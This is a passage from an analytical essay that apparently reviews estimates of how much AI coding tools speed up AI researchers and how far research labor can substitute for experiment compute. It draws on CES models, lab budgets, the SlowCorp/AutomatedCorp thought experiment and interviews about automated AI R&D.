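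The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. The value of the work has risen by a factor of 2.24, which is between the two speed-ups. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the same ordering holds for anyone who divides their time well, provided that doing α times as much of everything is worth α times as much.

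Kwa's formulas estimate the middle number, the gain in value. They allow for some code being barely useful, because they count each additional piece as worth less than the last. But they assume that this value falls along a particular smooth curve. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that for a task nobody did before AI and many people do now, the curve can be L-shaped, with almost no demand until the time it takes falls sharply, and a great deal after that. In that case, the time saved can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

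This could pull the uplift well below Kwa's estimate. Suppose AI makes a researcher twice as fast at the code they have always written, and 22 times as fast at throwaway tools they never used to bother with. They still spend half the week coding, with 70% of that time on the old kind of code and 30% on tools. They then write 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 22 = 8 times as much code as before. If the tools are worthless, the uplift is √1.4, or 1.18. But spending all their coding time on the old kind of code would give an uplift of √2, or 1.41, so a sensible researcher would build the tools only if they brought the uplift to at least that. A researcher who uses their time well could therefore write eight times as much code and get an uplift as low as 1.41, half of Kwa's 2.83.

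In this example, a line of tool code has to be worth only 9% as much as a line of the old code to justify the time. Kwa considers almost the same case, with speed-ups above 20 on code worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code, and agrees that it could bring the uplift below 2. The disagreement is over how much of Anthropic's code is like this. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guessed that people's current work would take them 3 to 20 times as long without AI, although the real engineering speed-up was about 1.6, which implies that a lot of the code is like this.

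### Coding for fun, and the rest of the week

Researchers may also write code that isn't worth their time. Directing an AI can be more fun than reading results, and METR's trial showed that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Kwa expects such code to inflate the count more as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness inflates it by a more constant factor. For this alone to bring the uplift down to 2, half of all merged code would have to be worthless, which seems too much for people who have plenty of other work to do.

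Kwa's assumption that AI leaves the rest of the week unchanged could be wrong in either direction. If AI made other research work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate of uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. But handing coding to AI may make the remaining work harder. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of someone who splits their time between coding and debugging, and is better at debugging code they wrote themselves. When AI takes over the coding, the debugging slows down. If researchers got 20% less done in the non-coding half of the week, the estimate would fall to 2.53, and if they got 50% less done, it would fall to 2.

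### Whose code?

The eightfold figure is an average over "active contributors", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started to code a little, they pull the average down, and the rise among engineers is more than eightfold. If occasional contributors have stopped coding, the average rises without anyone getting faster. Kwa thinks the second case is unlikely.

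An average also doesn't show how unevenly the gains are distributed. Suppose half the contributors produce 15 times as much code as before and the other half produce no more. The average is 8, but applying the square root to each person separately gives an average uplift of 2.44. The average uplift falls below 2 only when the split is extreme. For example, if a tenth of the staff produced 71 times as much and the rest stayed the same, it would be 1.74.

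The more serious concern is that not all contributors do research. Anthropic also sells software, and engineers who add features to its products count as contributors. Kwa concedes that if the gains were concentrated in such jobs, the uplift for research would be lower.

### Adding up the discounts

None of these problems has to be extreme to undermine the argument if several occur together. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, made this point in a reply to a draft, and Kwa published the reply with the note. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, Anthropic's staff produce only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the argument fails. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift would then be about 1.6. Rush still finds an uplift of 2 plausible, but objects to changing one's mind so much over a single metric.

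Rush's numbers are guesses, but modest ones, and they give almost the same result as estimates that don't use code counts. Redwood Research had put the figure at about 1.55 in April. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a similar estimate from the AI Futures team, which produced AI 2027. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gains in value were 1.4 to 2. A researcher uplift between 1.6 and 2.5 seems to fit the spring's evidence best, with close to even odds that it was above 2. Kwa's argument makes it hard to defend a figure like 1.2, which at b = 0.5 would mean that less than a fifth of the new code was real.

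Newer counts of code are unlikely to show how much research per person has grown. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, reports that one lab passed 30,000 merges a day by September. Naively applying Kwa's formula to this twelvefold rise would imply a further 3.5-fold gain in research per person within months, but merges aren't lines of code, and the lab may have hired people. Kwa's method also relies on the amount of code reflecting how researchers choose to spend their time, and that link weakens as agents do more of the coding on their own.

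METR described another approach on November 30, 2026. In a pilot, it randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fixing the task keeps padding and unneeded tools from counting as extra output, but comparing two models doesn't measure how much either one adds over working without AI.

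## Estimates of how far labor can replace compute for experiments

Even if AI doubles what each researcher gets done, the lab still has the same number of chips to run experiments on. The gain in software progress depends on how well the extra labor can substitute for additional compute.

The elasticity of substitution between coding and other work hardly affected Kwa's estimate, because researchers can move their hours between the two. A lab can't turn spare engineering hours into chips, so the elasticity between labor and compute matters a great deal for large changes in labor.

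### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Tom Davidson works through the economists' version of the problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It uses a CES function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α is the percentage by which Y rises when compute rises 1%. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the function is Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is below zero, compute and labor are complements, so the amount of each limits how far adding more of the other can raise Y.

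With compute fixed at 1 and ρ negative, the labor term L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. What remains is a ceiling:

maximum speed = α^(1/ρ)

Davidson sets α to one half. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, so no number of researchers, however brilliant, could make software progress more than 32 times as fast as today. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or less than 6. The formula also gives the speed for smaller increases in labor:

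| ρ | σ | Twice the labor | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Doubling labor gives nearly the same result in every row. The value of ρ makes little difference at the researcher uplift that labs seem to have had in the spring of 2026, roughly 1.6 to 2.5. It largely determines the results in the last column, which assumes unlimited labor. But unlimited engineering would not amount to unlimited labor, because good judgment would stay scarce.

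The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US factories is about 0.7. Epoch AI used their figure to argue that an acceleration driven only by software would soon fade. Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ, none of which are about AI research, range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

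### What labs pay for each input

Davidson treats α as less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to it, and labs' budgets provide a way to estimate it. Suppose a lab spends $200 million a year on experiment compute and $100 million on researchers. If another dollar spent on staff bought more progress than another dollar spent on chips, the lab would do better to shift money toward staff, and to keep shifting it until both dollars bought the same. Now suppose it buys 1% more of everything, for $3 million, and gets 1% more research done. One of those three million dollars went to staff, so staff account for a third of the 1%. Cunningham and colleagues derive the general rule for a lab that minimizes its costs:

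percentage gain from 1% more of an input = that input's share of research spending

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They get a similar number from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute 59% of the total. When they count only research staff, but include equity and a broader set of research costs, compute's share rises to about 75%. Their central figure for compute's share is 67%, so 1% more labor would add about 0.33% to research output.

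The $1 billion probably leaves out most of what OpenAI spent on experiments. Epoch AI puts the company's total research and development compute for 2024 at $5 billion, based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. That estimate includes $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training, and it relies on a guess that the company had spread its research compute costs over two years. Subtracting the roughly 10% that went to final training runs leaves $4.5 billion. The $700 million in salaries is then 13% of combined spending on labor and compute. But salaries are only part of what AI researchers earn. If they make up 40% of total pay, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes, staff cost $1.75 billion and labor's share was 28%. Some of those staff did no research, so the true share may be lower.

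OpenAI doesn't seem to be unusual in spending heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock market filings to make the same calculation for two Chinese developers. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These are shares of money, not computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Labs therefore have little compute they could shift to experiments. Without any final runs, OpenAI would have had only about 11% more to spend on everything else.

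Raising α from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2 and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

Like any elasticity, a cost share describes only small changes. A labor share of one third is compatible with a maximum speed-up from added labor of 1.5 times (if ρ is −1) or with no maximum (if ρ is 0). The rule also assumes that labs can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If finding, training and managing new people costs much more than their pay, an additional researcher is worth more than their salary, and the wage share understates how much labor matters. If labs misjudge what they need, the shares reflect those mistaken beliefs rather than how much each input actually contributes.

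The shares of labor and compute have probably changed since 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, roughly three times its 2025 budget, although much of this will serve customers. Labor and compute are also getting harder to separate. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This compute supplies labor, but it comes from the same pool as the compute for experiments.

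### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

To estimate the elasticity itself, one needs to see labs respond to large changes in prices. Whitfill and Wu look for such changes at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 2, a lab will respond to compute becoming 1% cheaper relative to staff by using 2% more compute per employee. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 0.5% more. For a lab that minimizes its costs,

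ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

so the slope of a line through the data is an estimate of σ. Each company gets its own constant, to allow for lasting differences between them.

Some of the data is rough. Employee counts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for their speed. The weakest variable is research compute, which no lab publishes. Whitfill and Wu divide Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three for every company and year, because one press report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

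With these data, σ comes out at 2.58. Labor would then be an excellent substitute for compute, and there would be no ceiling.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the frontier model. It replaces compute with the number of such experiments a lab can afford, which is its research compute divided by the training compute of its largest models, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. The equation becomes

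ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

Now σ comes out at −0.10, which means that compute and labor are very strong complements.

A simplified example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose that over several years the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, a lab grows from 100 to 1,000 employees, and both its frontier run and its research compute become 1,000 times as large. Measured in raw compute, the lab uses 100 times as much per employee after a tenfold fall in price, which gives a σ of 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs 100 times as much, because it needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The lab still runs the same number of these experiments, so the number per employee has fallen tenfold after a hundredfold rise in price, which gives a σ of 0.5. In both versions the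 lab spends a larger share of its budget on compute. The first version suggests that it readily replaced people with cheaper chips, while the second suggests that it spent more on experiments because labor couldn't easily replace them.

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model. It would mean that labs use more experiments per employee when experiments become relatively more expensive. The estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that σ is small. If σ is exactly zero, extra labor is useless without more experiments. But Whitfill and Wu's wider standard error, which allows for the guesswork in the data, is 0.42, so a σ of about 0.7 is still consistent with the data. With α at one half, a σ that high would allow a fivefold speed-up.

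They also reran both versions with different data and methods:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments | Company-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 | 27 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 | 23 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 | 11 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 | 27 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 | 27 |

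The fifth row is a partial exception to Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in all cases. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. This changes the result from no ceiling to a very high one, around 300 if α is one half.

The last row uses only the wage differences that local pay for skilled workers can explain, in case something else, such as researchers getting better at using compute, raised both wages and compute use. That helps with wages, but a bigger problem remains. Labs bought far more compute during these years for many reasons besides its price. They had found that larger models worked better, and investors were willing to pay for them. With only four companies, all growing at around the same time, a regression can do little to separate these causes.

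The assumption that research compute is always one third of training compute weakens the second version in particular, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year. The data therefore can't include a lab that ran fewer experiments and hired more people to compensate. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong for that reason.

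There is still one argument for preferring the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. This shows that something is wrong with the first version, but the second could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs.

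### Davidson's reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, closer to zero than nearly all the economic estimates, partly because he considers those estimates a poor guide. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about 2, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested a CES function over such a range. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

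Estimates over longer periods tend to show more substitution than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory whose workforce suddenly doubles can't do much with the extra workers in the first year, but over decades it can redesign production around them. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to adapt in this way within days or weeks.

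According to the Forethought note, a lab with abundant labor but no extra chips could optimize every part of its software, run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them earlier and come up with better ideas. It could also pursue progress that needs few large experiments, such as better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). A washing machine factory has no real equivalent of most of these options. Since a lab can choose whichever route suits its inputs, one route with a high ceiling may be enough. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible.

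Davidson's estimate depends heavily on that judgment. It is partly based on conversations with AI researchers, but it is still an opinion about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson admits that a skeptic can simply disagree. Much of the list also depends on research judgment. Abundant engineering labor would help a lab optimize its software and build tools that stop bad runs early, but it wouldn't supply better ideas and would only partly help with designing better experiments. Even if Davidson is right about the ceiling for unlimited labor of every kind, the ceiling for unlimited engineering labor could be much lower.

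Davidson's conclusion that compute bottlenecks would barely matter until labor had grown by several orders of magnitude is somewhat too strong. With 1,000 times the labor, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Davidson also gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year, despite arguing against a low ceiling.

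### Bob's lab

A critic of Davidson's note objected that the formula seems to treat today's ratio of labor to compute as special. In the critic's example, a lab has the same chips as a real one but only one researcher, Bob, who works a tenth as fast as a normal employee. If Bob sets α to one half and ρ to −0.4, the formula implies that even unlimited labor would make his progress less than 6 times as fast. But the real lab is obviously far more than 6 times as fast as Bob.

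Bob's mistake is in α. If the real lab has 1,000 researchers, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labor. With α set to one half for the real lab and ρ at −0.4, the CES formula puts Bob's speed at about a two-thousandth of the real lab's, and unlimited labor would make Bob's lab more than 10,000 times as fast. Labor is almost the only thing limiting Bob, so more chips would be nearly worthless to him. Davidson replies that real labs are clearly in neither this position nor the opposite one, because they pay very high prices for both talent and compute. This is a good reason to use a middling α today, but it also means that the ceiling on the speedup from adding labor depends on labs' current mix of inputs and will move as that mix changes.

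The historical version of the objection is stronger. By the critic's rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, while the number of people doing frontier research has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. The ratio of compute to labor has risen by a factor of at least 10,000. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weight today, compute had 97.5% of the weight in 2012, and hiring 10% more researchers would have sped up progress by only about 0.2%. That seems far too low. The formula also implies that labs should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute as it became abundant, but they spent a growing share. Davidson found this convincing and took it as further evidence that ρ is above −0.2 if the input is raw compute.

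But the objection is much weaker if researchers need experiments close to the frontier in size. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run. OpenAI's 2024 budget then covered about 900 experiments, counting all of that year's final runs together as the frontier run. Davidson guesses that this number has fallen a little over the past decade, because frontier runs have grown as fast as the compute for experiments or somewhat faster. Labor has grown perhaps tenfold, after allowing for less talented hires and duplicated work. With ρ at −0.4, labor's weight would then have fallen from about 72% to 50%, which is believable. This version also explains why labs keep spending more on compute, since they need more of it to run the same number of experiments.

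Davidson had already objected to this reply in the original note, arguing that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, progress should have slowed as labs became able to run fewer of them. But progress wouldn't necessarily slow if the number of experiments fell slightly while labor grew tenfold. Tracking the number of near-frontier experiments at each lab over time would be a better test, but there are no public figures for that.

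The comparison can also run the other way, from real labs to imaginary ones with far faster staff.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the frontier

How far labor can replace compute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a crux in the wider debate about rapid software progress. If improvements that work on small models also work on large ones, extra engineers can make up for missing compute by running many small experiments, but this won't work if the benefits of the best improvements only appear at scale.

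Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, swapped out its newer components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

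They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the earlier standard design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. It was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and it extrapolates to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. At 2023 levels, the estimated gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
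| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes combined | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. For someone training models with very little compute, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such improvements harder both to discover and to benefit from, since an important idea may look modest in a small test.

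The experiments themselves partly undermine that conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper improvement using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A careful comparison across several small sizes was enough, and that takes a lot of engineering but little compute. However, they knew in hindsight which design to test. Small experiments can also mislead researchers. The other big change corrected a faulty rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and later work traced the fault partly to the small models used to derive the rule. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some algorithms might hurt small models and help large ones, but they don't identify one.

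Their totals rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the compute levels to which their results are applied, and that the pattern might not hold that far. The study also leaves out post-training and experiments on data. Epoch AI thinks that better data explains much of the progress usually credited to algorithms, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Filtering text, writing synthetic examples and building practice environments take a lot of engineering. If this work drives much of the progress, cheap engineering could achieve more than the history of the Transformer suggests, although labs still have to train models to find out which data helps.

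Labs could measure the elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and experiment compute, or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would give a good estimate of α but almost no information about ρ, because doubling labor speeds up progress by 1.33 to 1.41 times for every ρ between −1 and 0. Distinguishing a ceiling of 2 on the speedup from a ceiling of 32 would require changing the amount of labor at least tenfold. No manager has experience with a change that large, but Cunningham and colleagues also propose an experiment that uses AI agents instead of staff, which could vary labor that much.

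## Thought experiments and interviews about faster staff with the same compute

No lab has published an experiment that tests how much faster staff would speed up progress with the same compute. For very large increases in labor, the available evidence is what informed people think would happen.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three AI companies with the same total compute but very different staff. They measure compute in H100-years, the work one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year. The last row of the table shows staff multiplied by time.

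| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of today's frontier labs | Like today's labs after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
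| Total labor (person-years) | About 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |

NormalCorp is roughly what a frontier lab might become. SlowCorp is the same lab with fewer people, no star employees, and everyone working at one-fiftieth of the speed. AutomatedCorp has fully automated research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, with a larger increase in headcount. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why the step to AutomatedCorp would speed up progress so much less than the step to NormalCorp.

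*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose many signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, briefly makes the same argument, saying that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

The companies have the same compute but differ in how much thought goes into using it. NormalCorp has one person-year of labor for every 2,500 H100-years, and AutomatedCorp has one for every H100-year. A commenter on the post described the change as having more people who can think for longer between experiments, and suspected that the returns to longer thinking diminish quickly. If that is right, AutomatedCorp's figure could be well below 10.

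### Is losing labor the mirror image of gaining it?

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the two steps might differ in several ways. Each additional worker adds less, because workers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. To allow for this, the post gives NormalCorp only 5 times SlowCorp's staff, but gives AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's. This treats each increase as worth about a threefold gain in working speed. Another commenter still preferred 10 to 20, arguing that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt replied that speed matters more than the number of workers. Even with a harsh penalty for adding workers, 50 times the staff would be worth a fivefold gain in speed, on top of the fiftyfold gain from working faster.

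A week is also awkwardly short for people, who need time to get started on anything. Greenblatt expects that cutting a year to a week would hurt more than stretching it to 50 years would help. If a few excellent researchers produce most of the progress, SlowCorp loses more by losing them than AutomatedCorp gains by raising everyone else to their level.

Hardware can distort the comparison too. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a company with one week couldn't finish one however many chips it had. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore this, but one commenter couldn't, and proposed a version in which all three companies have the same 200,000 chips for 50 years and SlowCorp's staff work one four-hour session a year. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to get a lot more done than the original, which suggests that some of the intuition about SlowCorp comes from the hardware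 constraint.

The most important objection is that labs have adapted to their current mix of labor and compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, and a critic in the comments doubted that anyone would know what to do with them. If AI research had developed with so few people, labs would have automated far more of their routine experiments and learned to finish huge training runs in a day. A SlowCorp with that history would still be slower than a real lab, but much faster than one that suddenly lost nearly all its labor. So part of SlowCorp's slowdown comes from the sudden change, which would not give AutomatedCorp a corresponding speedup.

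Greenblatt replies that labs have already worked with very different mixes of labor and compute as their compute grew, so the range of mixes that work can't be narrow. The critic had pointed out that this growth was gradual and gave labs time to adjust, but also conceded that AutomatedCorp would have enough labor to adapt quickly. The need to adapt is therefore a good reason to think the tenfold gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is too large to use as a guide, but a weak reason to expect AutomatedCorp to disappoint.

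Complementarity is a stronger reason. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of growing wheat with land and water: a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest, while a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. The CES function shows how large this effect could be. With their discount for additional staff, each step changes effective labor by a factor of roughly 160. If labor and compute have equal weight at NormalCorp, and differences in quality are left out, the results are:

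| ρ | NormalCorp's speed relative to SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp's speed relative to NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 times | 13 times |
| −0.2 | 23 times | 7 times |
| −0.4 | 38 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 80 times | 2 times |

The two steps match only at ρ = 0. Below that, the worse SlowCorp does, the less AutomatedCorp gains. Someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be only 4 times as fast as a normal lab. A strong intuition about SlowCorp is therefore evidence for a large speed-up only if there is some other reason to think that ρ is close to zero.

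Greenblatt also asks readers to imagine aliens who have our compute but work at one-fiftieth of our speed. To them, NormalCorp would look like a fantastic automated company, and they could make all the same arguments that it wouldn't be much faster. If we can't tell whether we are in their position, we should expect similar gains from the next speedup.

But a lab can tell, at least roughly. Like Bob, the aliens would have little reason to buy chips, because at ρ = −0.4, 10% more compute would bring them only about 1% more progress. Real labs want more compute, which is evidence that they aren't short of labor in the way SlowCorp is. Greenblatt doubts that anyone can work out from such observations how much more labor would help, and thinks it would take experiments. That seems right, but the same doubt applies equally to his guess of 20.

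### Five researchers and 900 times the labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) bases its numbers on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues. Each copy would have the same skills as the original and think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labor. The copies would run on additional chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent pace.

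The researchers first estimated how much faster a big project they had worked on would have gone. Then they estimated how long the whole field would take to make several years' worth of normal progress:

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Normal progress, and the time it would take | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
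| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3 to 10 times |

All five researchers expected a real acceleration, but none expected anything close to 900 times. They agreed on little else. Researchers 1 and 5 thought the speed-up would grow over longer periods, while Researcher 4 thought it would shrink from 10 times to about 3 times.

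Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the answers range from 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Without Researcher 3, the mean would be between 3 and 4. The question was about overall progress, and they attribute half of that to training compute, which the copies don't speed up, so they double the mean of 5 to about 10. With labor and compute weighted equally, the CES function also gives about 10 for 900 times the labor at ρ = −0.2. But if 30 copies are worth much less than a thirtyfold gain in speed, ρ = 0 fits just as well. The individual answers vary too much to rule out any value of ρ that people seriously defend.

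Most of the five researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that their lab already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more staff would mostly lengthen the queue. Another listed many possible improvements to model designs, data, numerical precision and training settings, but said that each would still need compute to test. One researcher also warned that people might create work for each other because they would have to review each other's code, as happens in real companies that add engineers to a project.

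A larger set of interviews identified similar obstacles but produced no estimates of speed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews and data in 5. Compute came up in a larger share of the Forethought interviews, but the Forethought scenario had already removed any shortage of labor, which made compute the obvious constraint to mention. Neither group is a random sample. Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts. Field and colleagues recruited 10 of theirs through contacts and referrals, and only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited agreed to take part.

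### Ways around the compute limit

The Forethought interviewers also asked how abundant labor could get more out of the same chips. Small experiments seemed the most promising route. Their code often takes longer to write than to run, so fast coders could try many more ideas with little compute. But several techniques work only at scale. One researcher doubted that training on human feedback, which worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4, would have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all.

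Labs could also shift toward work that needs less compute. Examples included better prompts and scaffolding, many more specialized versions of existing models, and training data written by large teams of AI researchers. One researcher thought fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task, was limited more by talent than by compute.

Opinions differed most about designing better experiments. One researcher's gut reaction was that even near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do." Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a lab that could pick more of those would gain a lot. Estimates for the separate improvements varied just as widely:

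| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.5–2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times | 10–100 times |
| 4 | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "Massively speeds things up" | Hardly matters |
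| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times | 1.05 times |

If the improvements were independent, their combined effect would be the product of their separate effects. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate a geometric mean of 14 for these products, compared with about 5 for the direct answers. Much of the difference comes from Researcher 3, whose estimates multiply to 400 even at their low ends, while the direct answer was 20. Researcher 5's estimates, by contrast, multiply to only about 1.5, although that researcher expected overall progress to go 3 to 10 times as fast.

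The direct answers could still be right. Most of the separate estimates cover only the experimental part of a project, and the improvements overlap, since a bug wastes less compute in a smaller experiment. The list also omits other benefits, such as faster coding and more ideas. But the interviewees would presumably have given more consistent answers if they had been able to picture the automated lab clearly. In March 2024 they had no AI agents that could do a full day's engineering unaided, so they had little to base that picture on. Repeating the interviews now, with people who direct many agents every day, would be cheap and probably much more informative.

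### From two polls to a sevenfold gain

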